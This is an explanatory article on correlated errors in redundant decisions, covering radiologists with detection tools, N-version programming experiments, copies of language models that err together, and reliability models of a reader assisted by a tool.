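# When a human reader and a machine find the same cases hard: correlated difficulty and the dependability of joint decisions

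## How a person and a machine can miss the same case

In several kinds of inspection, a person and an automated detector examine the same item. For example, a radiologist and an image-analysis program both search a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for cancer, or a security officer and an algorithm both search a suitcase scan. Engineers call this arrangement redundant because two components can do the same job, and one can catch what the other misses. The idea is older than electronic machines. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, credit Charles Babbage as probably the first to advocate using two computers, at a time when a computer was a person who did arithmetic.

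Redundancy fails when the person and the machine err on the same case. Their individual error rates alone don't determine how often this happens. If each errs on 6% of cases, they may hardly ever err together, or they may do so almost every time one of them errs. Much depends on whether they find the same cases hard.

A case is one item to be judged, such as one woman's set of mammograms. The reader is the person who judges it. The machine is the detector or classifier that judges the same case, or marks places on it for the reader to check.

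### Misses, false alarms and two simple rules

A yes-or-no judgment can go wrong in two ways. In breast screening, a false negative is a decision not to recall a woman who has cancer, and a false positive is a decision to recall a woman who does not. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or machine flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it does not flag. The number of false positives per cancer found also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have cancer.

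In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the radiologists who read first averaged a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 84.5%. At those rates, if 6 of 1,000 women had cancer, the radiologists would flag about 5 of them and about 154 of the 994 healthy women, so only about 3% of the women flagged would have the disease. Readers in routine screening recall far fewer people, but most of their recalls are still false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 screening cases, the first human reader recalled 5.5% of women and found 7.54 cancers per 1,000. The AI system had a recall rate of 6.5% and found 9.33 per 1,000.

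A screening programme with two opinions on each mammogram needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Under the rule "recall if either flags", the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it, so misses fall. But a false alarm from either is enough to recall a healthy woman, so false alarms rise. The rule "recall only if both flag" has the opposite effects. A programme using the first rule can limit false alarms by reviewing flagged cases before recalling anyone. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, the AI served as a third reader, and a case that any of the three flagged went to a consensus meeting.

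A small example from bowel cancer shows how both rules work and what goes wrong when the errors coincide. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined patients who took the same test for blood in the stool twice. Ten had cancer and 1,299 did not.

| Rule | Cancers found (of 10) | False alarms (of 1,299) |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9 | 129 |
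| Either test positive | 9 | 177 |
| Both tests positive | 8 | 63 |

If the two tests had erred independently, the either rule should have reached a sensitivity of 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 98%. The false alarms are better evidence because there are many more of them. Both tests raised false alarms on the same 63 people, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

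### Difficulty and the covariance identity

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, separate two benefits of a second opinion. Some errors are lapses that occur more or less at random, and repeating the task removes many of them. Other errors are partly systematic, since each reader and each algorithm is more likely to fail on some cases than on others. Repetition does little to reduce these errors. Diversity, meaning that the two parties tend to fail on different cases, helps more.

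The difficulty of case x for human readers, h(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen reader fails on it. Its difficulty for the machine, m(x), is the probability that the machine fails on it. The case mix, p(x), is how often each kind of case occurs where the system operates. The reader's overall failure rate, H, is the average of h(x) over the case mix, and the machine's, M, is the average of m(x) over the same mix.

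If the reader and the machine work apart, their errors are conditionally independent: for any given case, learning that the machine failed does not change the probability that the reader fails. The probability that both fail on case x is then the product h(x)·m(x), and averaging over the case mix gives

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) h(x) m(x).

The covariance of the two difficulties is the average product of their deviations from their means:

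cov(h, m) = Σ p(x) [h(x) − H] [m(x) − M] = Σ p(x) h(x) m(x) − H·M.

Putting the two lines together yields the central identity:

**P(both fail) = H·M + cov(h, m)**

H·M is the product of the two failure rates. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the reader tend to be hard for the machine too, a pattern called correlated difficulty here. Reliability engineers derived this result for independently written programs, and Strigini and colleagues applied it to a radiologist using a detection tool. It holds both for missed cancers, where x ranges over the cases with cancer, and for false alarms, where x ranges over the healthy cases.

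Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard for both a human reader and a machine, and each fails on 1% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Each has an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of cases, or one in 40. This is about seven times the 0.35%, or one in 287, obtained by multiplying the two overall rates.

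The two err independently on any given case, but a case the machine fails on is more likely to be hard. Only a tenth of all cases are hard, yet they account for about 85% of the machine's failures. The reader therefore fails on about 43% of the cases the machine fails on, compared with 5.9% of all cases. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

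A machine's overall accuracy gives no hint of any of this. Keep the reader as before and compare three machines, each of which fails on 5.9% of cases:

| Machine | Fails on easy cases | Fails on hard cases | Covariance (percentage points) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the reader is weak | 1% | 50% | +2.16 | 2.51% |
| Equally weak everywhere | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0 | 0.35% |
| Strong where the reader is weak | 6.44% | 1% | −0.24 | 0.11% |

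Multiplying the two failure rates gives the correct joint failure rate only for the machine that fails equally often on easy and hard cases. For the machine that fails on just 1% of the hard cases, in exchange for more failures on easy ones, the joint failure rate is less than a third of what it would be under independence. Strigini and colleagues conclude that in mammography, an algorithm that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

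Correlated difficulty is not bad for every purpose. Let c₁ be the covariance among cases with the disease and c₀ the covariance among cases without it. The standard formulas, given for example in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection of sheep, are:

- Either rule: sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c₁]; specificity = Sp₁Sp₂ + c₀.
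- Both rule: sensitivity = Se₁Se₂ + c₁; specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c₀].

Under the either rule, overlapping misses lower sensitivity, but overlapping false alarms raise specificity, because two false alarms about the same healthy person cause only one needless recall. In the bowel cancer data, the either rule had a specificity of 86.4%, compared with the 81.1% expected if false alarms had been independent.

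Difficulty is hard to observe because most cases get only one or a few readings. But researchers can record whether each party was right on each case, then subtract the product of the two failure rates from the rate at which both failed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the result excess joint error. They put 3,957 questions, many of them about spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems, to panels of three people and to an AI model. The unaided panels were right on 62.5% and the model on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0%, so the excess was 9 percentage points.

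Errors are less correlated between people and machines than between one machine and another. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models. The gap is wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four AI models tried to recognise synthetic legal evidence. Over 999 images, correctness correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between models. Both results fit a remark in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that tests that work in similar ways tend to agree more in their wrong results.

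### The floor under any choice between two answers

When a reader and a machine are both wrong on a yes-or-no decision, they have given the same answer. Any rule that chooses between their answers will then be wrong too, whether it picks the reader's answer, the machine's, or that of whichever is more confident. The error rate of such a rule therefore cannot fall below P(both fail).

The panels and the model that Shi and colleagues tested were both wrong on 22.0% of questions, so even a perfect chooser would have been right on only 78.0%. That would still have been a large gain, 12.7 percentage points over the model alone. A chooser can raise the better party's accuracy by at most the smaller of two shares: the cases only the person gets right (here 12.7%) and the cases only the machine gets right (15.5%). A chooser can therefore achieve complementarity, meaning higher accuracy than both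 the person alone and the machine alone, only if neither share is zero. Actual rules have error rates above the 22.0% floor because they must also pick the right party wherever the two disagree, and they sometimes pick the wrong one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share of items that both missed, with a wider gap in accuracy between people and model. People were right on 49.9% of 952 items and the model on 68.9%, and neither was right on 211 items (22.2%). The people's answers therefore could not have corrected roughly seven in ten of the model's errors, whatever method was used to combine them.

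The floor limits rules that choose between finished answers, but a rule that also uses each party's degree of suspicion can in principle do better. For example, if 1% of cases have cancer, and the reader and the machine each put the chance of cancer in a particular case at 40%, both answer no at a threshold of 50%. Yet each has found enough evidence to raise the odds of cancer 66-fold from the starting 1 to 99. If their evidence is independent given whether cancer is present, the combined odds are 44 to 1, a probability of about 98%. This works only where both had some suspicion, so it can't catch a tumour that neither noticed at all.

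### Shared difficulty and influence

The identity above assumed that the reader and the machine work separately. Often, though, the reader sees the machine's output before deciding, and automation bias can then cause further joint errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when it is wrong. A reader who would have noticed a tumour unaided may miss it because the machine left that part of the image unmarked. Researchers looked for this effect in studies of ImageChecker, a detection tool for mammograms. Shared difficulty, by contrast, produces joint failures even when the reader and the machine never communicate.

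A machine's influence on the reader can undo the benefit of choosing it well. The machine discussed earlier, which is strong where the reader is weak, misses 5.9% of cases. An unaided reader would miss only about 1.8% of those, since most are easy for a person. If the absence of a flag from the machine raised that figure to 20%, the share of all cases that both miss would rise about elevenfold, from 0.11% to 1.2%, with no change in the machine.

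Shi and colleagues report a pattern of this kind. On questions that the model got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, but panels that had seen three candidate answers from an AI assistant were right only 20.6% of the time. On questions that the model got right, assisted panels did 7.3 points better than unaided ones. The two changes nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, and an evaluator who looked at the average would have seen almost no effect. The comparison is observational, because different people took part in each condition and the records do not show that they were randomly assigned. Not every experiment found a loss. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers on items where the model had little confidence, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points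 where it was wrong.

If a reader misses a tumour that the machine also missed, the machine's failure to flag it may have misled the reader, or the reader may have been going to miss it anyway. Records of assisted readers alone cannot separate these two causes, so readings of the same cases without the machine are also needed. The distinction matters for design, because hiding the machine's output until the reader has committed to an answer removes its influence on that answer but does not reduce shared difficulty. Reducing shared difficulty requires a machine or a reader that fails on different cases.

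## Software versions that failed on the same inputs

Engineers guard against worn-out parts by installing spares, such as a second pump, because two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. Spare copies of a program do not protect against mistakes in its design, because every copy contains the same mistakes and fails on the same inputs. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. A simpler variant has two versions, either of which can trigger an action such as shutting down a reactor, so the system fails only if both versions fail on the same input.

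Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses of the technique. Two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Two programs also ran railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed at all.

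Independent failures were attractive partly because they would make very high reliability easier to demonstrate. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, testers who want 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000 must run it on about 4,600 inputs without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 4.6 million. But if two programs fail independently, each once in 1,000 inputs, both will fail on the same input only once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each would be enough to demonstrate that. Some advocates concluded that each version needed less testing, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

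All of this assumed that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. An experiment can, however, test it at more ordinary failure rates.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

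John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine had 27 students each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other.

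Before entering the study, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation.

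The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 if failures were independent. The standard deviation of the predicted number is about 11, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations too high (z = 100.51), and a z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. More than half of the joint failures involved at least three programs. Three programs failed together on 343 inputs, and between four and eight did so on another 361.

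Some pairs of programs were almost useless as backups for each other. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in a million, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. But programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. This assumption caused between 71 and 206 failures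 in each of their programs, but more than one of the programs failed because of it on only eight inputs.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. The pair therefore failed about 54 times less often than a single program, but about 36 times more often than the 0.36 inputs in a million expected if failures were independent. Reliability also varied a lot around these averages. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the possible three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

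### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticised the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In one, testing and inspection before acceptance had uncovered 82 faults in six programs, with only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence, and that counting identical faults cannot test for it. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and many did in Knight and Leveson's data, sometimes even when the faults were in unrelated parts of the code.

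The critics also blamed a casual programming process and poor testing, but the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one UCLA experiment failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA team may have chosen difficult inputs. The critics also complained that the six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that it was short because it prescribed no algorithms. The 64-page specification in the latest UCLA experiment told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

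Critics also objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, a voter finds no majority, so it at least does not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. They added that a recount comparing the outputs element by element, as the critics had wanted, gave identical results.

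The best evidence in Knight and Leveson's favour is a replication, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group under David Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson's reply could not settle how far the result extends to large programs written by professionals. All the experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the problem they set. They did note that their most experienced programmer, who had worked professionally for more than ten years, had produced failures that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

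### One population of programs: the variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicated. They considered the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Hiring a team amounts to drawing one program at random from this population, and hiring two teams that work separately amounts to two independent draws.

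Each input x is a case, and its difficulty, θ(x), is the share of programs in the population that fail on it. Averaged over the case mix p(x), the failure rate of a randomly drawn program is

μ = Σ p(x) θ(x).

Two independently drawn programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) θ(x)².

The variance of the difficulty is its average squared distance from the mean:

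σ² = Σ p(x) [θ(x) − μ]² = Σ p(x) θ(x)² − μ².

Substituting the second line into the third and rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

**P(both fail) = μ² + σ²**

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the joint failure rate if the versions failed independently. The second term is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the joint failure rate is never lower than that product. The joint rate equals the product only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

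Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy population of four possible programs, A, B, C and D, which a team produces with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Input | Share of inputs in use | Programs that fail | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | B, C | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | A, B, C | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | D | 0.3 |

A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, the average of the squared difficulties, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, a 170-fold improvement over a single program.

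If one program has failed on an input, the probability that a second program also fails on it is the joint failure rate divided by μ, which is μ + σ²/μ. In Knight and Leveson's data, a randomly chosen program had a 0.07% chance of failing on an input, but about a 1.8% chance if another randomly chosen program had failed on it.

Eckhardt and Lee show that whether failures are independent depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, so versions can fail together even when every input has a low difficulty. In one of their examples, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it actually takes 17.

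Inputs with a difficulty above one half are worse still for a majority vote, because adding versions makes the system less reliable on them. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a larger panel of programs is more likely than a smaller one to return a wrong majority on it.

### What separating the teams guarantees

Eckhardt and Lee make the generous assumption that the two programs fail independently on any given input. Separating the teams is meant to achieve this, but even perfect separation leaves the penalty σ², because it doesn't make hard inputs easier.

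In practice, the separation between teams is rarely perfect. Teams share a specification, and when one of them finds an error in it, the managers send a correction to all. Suppose the specification is ambiguous about some input, and the managers notice this in half of all projects. If they issue a clarification, each team has a 1% chance of failing on the input, and if they don't, each has a 41% chance. Each team's overall chance of failure is then 21%, and two independent teams would both fail 4.4% of the time. The actual figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.41², or 8.4%, because either both teams get the clarification or neither does. So their failures are not independent even on a single, fixed input.

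The clarification was still worth sending, because without it both teams would always face the 41% risk and would fail together 16.8% of the time. A shared influence can therefore make failures less frequent while making them more dependent, and engineers who isolate their teams to preserve independence may lose more than they gain. Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 partly for this kind of reason. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing judged that multiple versions would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

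Dependence can even be useful when it is deliberate. If the second team tests its program most heavily on the inputs where the first team's program failed, the second program becomes less likely to fail on those inputs.

### Two methods: the variance becomes a covariance

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose a manager requires one team to use method A and the other to use method B, where the methods might differ in programming language, design technique or testing. Engineers call this forced diversity. There are then two populations of programs, and each input x has two difficulties, a(x) for programs written with method A and b(x) for those written with method B.

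The covariance identity from the previous section then applies, with the two methods in place of the reader and the machine:

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) a(x) b(x) = μ_A μ_B + cov(a, b).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two methods' overall failure rates. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, and when it is, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

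Littlewood and Miller's result, rather than Eckhardt and Lee's, applies to a person and a machine. A radiologist learns from medical training and years of looking at images, while a detection program is produced by an algorithm and a set of examples. They come from different populations in Littlewood and Miller's sense, so the penalty in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is not inevitable for them. The identity also covers a single machine, such as one a hospital buys. If the machine always gives the same output for the same case, a case's difficulty for it is 1 if the machine gets it wrong and 0 otherwise.

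Forced diversity has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since [a(x) − b(x)]² is never negative, a(x)·b(x) never exceeds the average of a(x)² and b(x)². The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is therefore never higher than the average of the rates for two A programs and for two B programs, and it is lower whenever the difficulties differ on some input that occurs. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, for systems that need only one working version, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five versions and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split.

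But the condition "other things being equal" matters, because a different method may also be a worse one. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Method A fails on 1% of the first kind and 5% of the second, while method B fails on 20% of the first and 4% of the second.

| Pair | Joint failure rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two A programs | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| One A, one B | 0.20% | 0.36% |

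The mixed pair has a negative covariance and fails clearly less often than it would if its two programs failed independently. It still fails more often than two programs written by the better method. Low correlation does not make up for a bad second component, and the same is true when a machine assists a human reader.

The rule can also fail for majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions built by different methods of equal average quality can form a less reliable system than three versions built by one method.

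There is little evidence of negative covariance between real programs. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in a second experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They advise engineers to measure the dependence between versions and never assume it.

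Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same mathematics to redundant hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. If some conditions are harsher than others on all components, redundant parts fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Using components of different kinds can again reduce or reverse this effect.

The same reasoning applies to methods for finding faults in a single program. Each fault is a case, and its difficulty is the probability that a method misses it. Suppose testing has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half of all faults and a 50% chance of missing each fault in the other half, so it misses 30% overall. A second, independent round of the same testing leaves 13% of the faults undetected, not the 9% you get by multiplying 30% by 30%. If the second round is instead a code inspection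 with the two probabilities reversed, which also misses 30% overall, only 5% remain.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment on eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They suggest that people who create tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

### Measured difficulty

The size of the penalty depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, and measuring that takes many programs written for the same task, which programming contests supply. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) reports data on about 3,000 first attempts at a fairly simple mathematical problem. On the easiest input 10.1% of the programs failed, and on the hardest 22.8% did. Compared with the toy example above, difficulty here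 is almost uniform across inputs.

Bishop and Strigini show how to turn such a range into a limit on the penalty. Let k be the difficulty of the hardest input divided by that of the easiest. For a given k, the worst case mix contains only the easiest and hardest inputs, and the joint failure rate can then be at most (k + 1)²/4k times the rate that independence predicts. For the contest problem, k is 2.25 and the limit is 1.17, so two programs from this population will on average fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts, however often each input occurs. The limit would be about 3 for a k of 10 and about 25 for a k of 100.

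So the penalty can be small. But difficulty varied little here partly because the programs were poor. One in ten failed on even the easiest input, which makes them too unreliable to protect a reactor. In software that handles most inputs almost perfectly, the lowest difficulty is close to zero, so k is enormous and the limit is not reassuring.

*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a much larger study, also found correlated failures. It used a contest archive of more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. A pair of reliable programs was on average about 100 times less likely than a single one to fail undetected, but if failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000 for programs that each fail on one input in 10,000. One plausible explanation is that debugging removes simple mistakes, which can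 affect any input, and leaves misunderstandings that cause failures on only a few awkward inputs.

The archive also allowed a test of forced diversity. Pairs of programs written in different languages, chosen from C, C++ and Pascal, did only slightly better than pairs written in the same language, presumably because a programmer who misunderstands a problem will misunderstand it in any language.

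### Copies of a language model

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Copies of one model closely match Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions, because each answer is a random draw from the same source and the copies need not communicate.

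Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often such copies err together on a judgment task rather than a programming task. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions about what a hint means. Five models (four versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini) read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player was using. In a team of three copies, each judged the same player separately.

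All three copies of a Claude model were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5. To see how much of this excess came from shared difficulty, Beaumaster and Schrater used a statistical model based only on how hard each player was to read and how accurate each language model was. It predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. This accounted for all of the excess in the two least accurate models. For the most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as frequent as the statistical model predicted, which suggests blind spots peculiar to Opus.

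Higher accuracy added little redundancy. Among players who had received a hint, which gave the models some evidence about them, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Opus 5.5. The rate at which all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies had erred independently, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread such a player, three further copies all did the same 78% of the time. At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but its copies' errors overlapped just as much.

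Mixing models, a form of forced diversity, modestly reduced joint failures. For 7.5% of the hinted players, every member of a team drawn from the four Claude models was wrong, compared with 9.0% for teams of three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the other models were less accurate than Opus. Mixing removed failures caused by one model's particular weaknesses, but not those on players that all the models found hard.

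People also tend to get the same cases wrong. Beaumaster and Schrater examined existing records of people who labelled small photographs, judged the emotions of actors in video clips, or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about the same photograph 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and about the same clip or forecast 2.7 times as often.

In the forecasting data, forecasters randomly assigned the same training were no more likely to err together than those assigned different training, after adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have caused the difference.

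## The 2003 reliability model of a radiologist using a detection tool

Littlewood and Miller's formula leaves out how a detection tool can influence a radiologist who sees its output before deciding. In 2003, Strigini and colleagues at City University in London published a model that includes this influence.

Medical trials usually compare results with and without a tool but don't examine how the person and the tool interact. Reliability engineers divide a system into components, estimate how often each fails on each kind of case, and calculate how often the whole system will fail. They can then predict results under untested conditions. Breast screening needs such predictions because fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer. A trial that kept this proportion would take far too long, so organisers include a much higher proportion of cancers, and the results may differ in the clinic.

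The tool in the model scans a digitised mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on features that the reader should examine. It is meant to make up for the reader's lapses of attention. Only the reader decides whether to recall the woman. The instructions firmly discourage readers from treating prompts as a diagnosis, and the prompts appear on low-resolution copies of the X-rays to reinforce this.

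The model covers only women who have cancer, so every failure in it is a miss. The machine fails if it does not mark the signs of cancer, even if it marks something else. The reader fails by not recalling the woman. Since the reader makes the final decision, the system fails exactly when the reader does.

### The parallel detection model

Suppose the reader first examines the mammogram without prompts, then looks at the prompts and gives each prompted feature the same attention as the features already noticed. The task then has two parts, detecting features and judging them. Either the reader or the tool can detect a cancer, but only the reader can judge it. Together they miss a cancer if neither detects it, or if at least one detects it but the reader judges it harmless.

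If the tool overlooks a tumour with probability m, the reader overlooks it with probability d and misjudges a noticed tumour with probability c, and all three events are independent, then

P(miss) = m·d + c(1 − m·d).

For example, a reader who overlooks 20% of tumours and misjudges 10% of the rest misses 28% of tumours when working alone. With a tool that overlooks 10%, the figure falls to 11.8%. Even with a tool that overlooked nothing, the reader would still miss the 10% they misjudge.

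Strigini and colleagues did not expect independence to hold. Even if the reader and the tool search separately, the same tumours may be hard for both to detect, so a covariance must be added to m·d, as in the software results. If the covariance were 3 percentage points, the pair in the example would miss 14.5% of cancers.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses a simpler version of this calculation to argue against safety tests that judge an AI system as if it worked alone. In one example, a laboratory researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, and Radpour multiplies 0.2 by 0.3 to get a joint failure rate of 6%. This leaves out the covariance and the chance that the researcher dismisses a correct warning. With those two miss rates, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from 0% to 20%. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit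 depends on weakly correlated errors and on people acting on warnings, and recommends that benchmarks measure both.

Strigini and colleagues doubted whether readers work the way the parallel model assumes. This was a deeper problem than covariance, which alone would not have made the model unusable. Readers may not notice and judge features in separate steps, and no one knows how to observe where one step ends and the other begins, so researchers would struggle to estimate d and c. A reader may also judge a feature differently depending on whether the reader or the tool detected it.

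The unaided search may change too. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) describes the worry that readers search less thoroughly when they know they will search again with the tool.

Readers may not even search the X-rays without the prompts first. Looking at both together is quicker, and often nothing in the clinic prevents it. The order seems to matter. In Kunar's experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants who searched before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the prompts from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Strigini and colleagues suggest designing the working procedure so that the parallel model's assumptions hold, and Kunar's result is a separate reason to enforce an unaided first search.

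### The sequential model

The second model makes no assumptions about how the reader works. The tool processes the mammogram, and the reader receives the X-rays and the tool's output and makes a decision. The model needs three probabilities for each case x:

- m(x), the probability that the machine fails;
- s(x), the probability that the reader fails when the machine succeeds;
- f(x), the probability that the reader fails when the machine fails.

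The reader's overall probability of failing on x is

[1 − m(x)]·s(x) + m(x)·f(x),

and averaging this over the case mix p(x) gives the failure rate of the system. Because no two mammograms are alike, researchers cannot estimate these probabilities case by case. They have to group cancers into classes of similar difficulty, and x then stands for a class.

Since s and f can take any values, the model can describe a reader who follows the tool, ignores it or finds it distracting. This generality also means that s and f have to be estimated from readers who are using the tool, not from the abundant records of unaided readers.

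### The importance index

Strigini and colleagues define the importance index as the difference between the reader's two failure probabilities:

**t(x) = f(x) − s(x).**

If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the machine succeeds or fails. Substituting s(x) + t(x) for f(x) turns the reader's probability of failing on x into

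s(x) + m(x)·t(x).

For any one class of cases, the reader's failure probability is a linear function of the machine's, with slope t(x). It falls to s(x) as the machine's falls to zero, so improving the machine cannot take it below s(x) unless the reader changes too.

Let S, M and T be the averages of s(x), m(x) and t(x) over the case mix. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

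**P(reader fails) = S + M·T + cov(m, t).**

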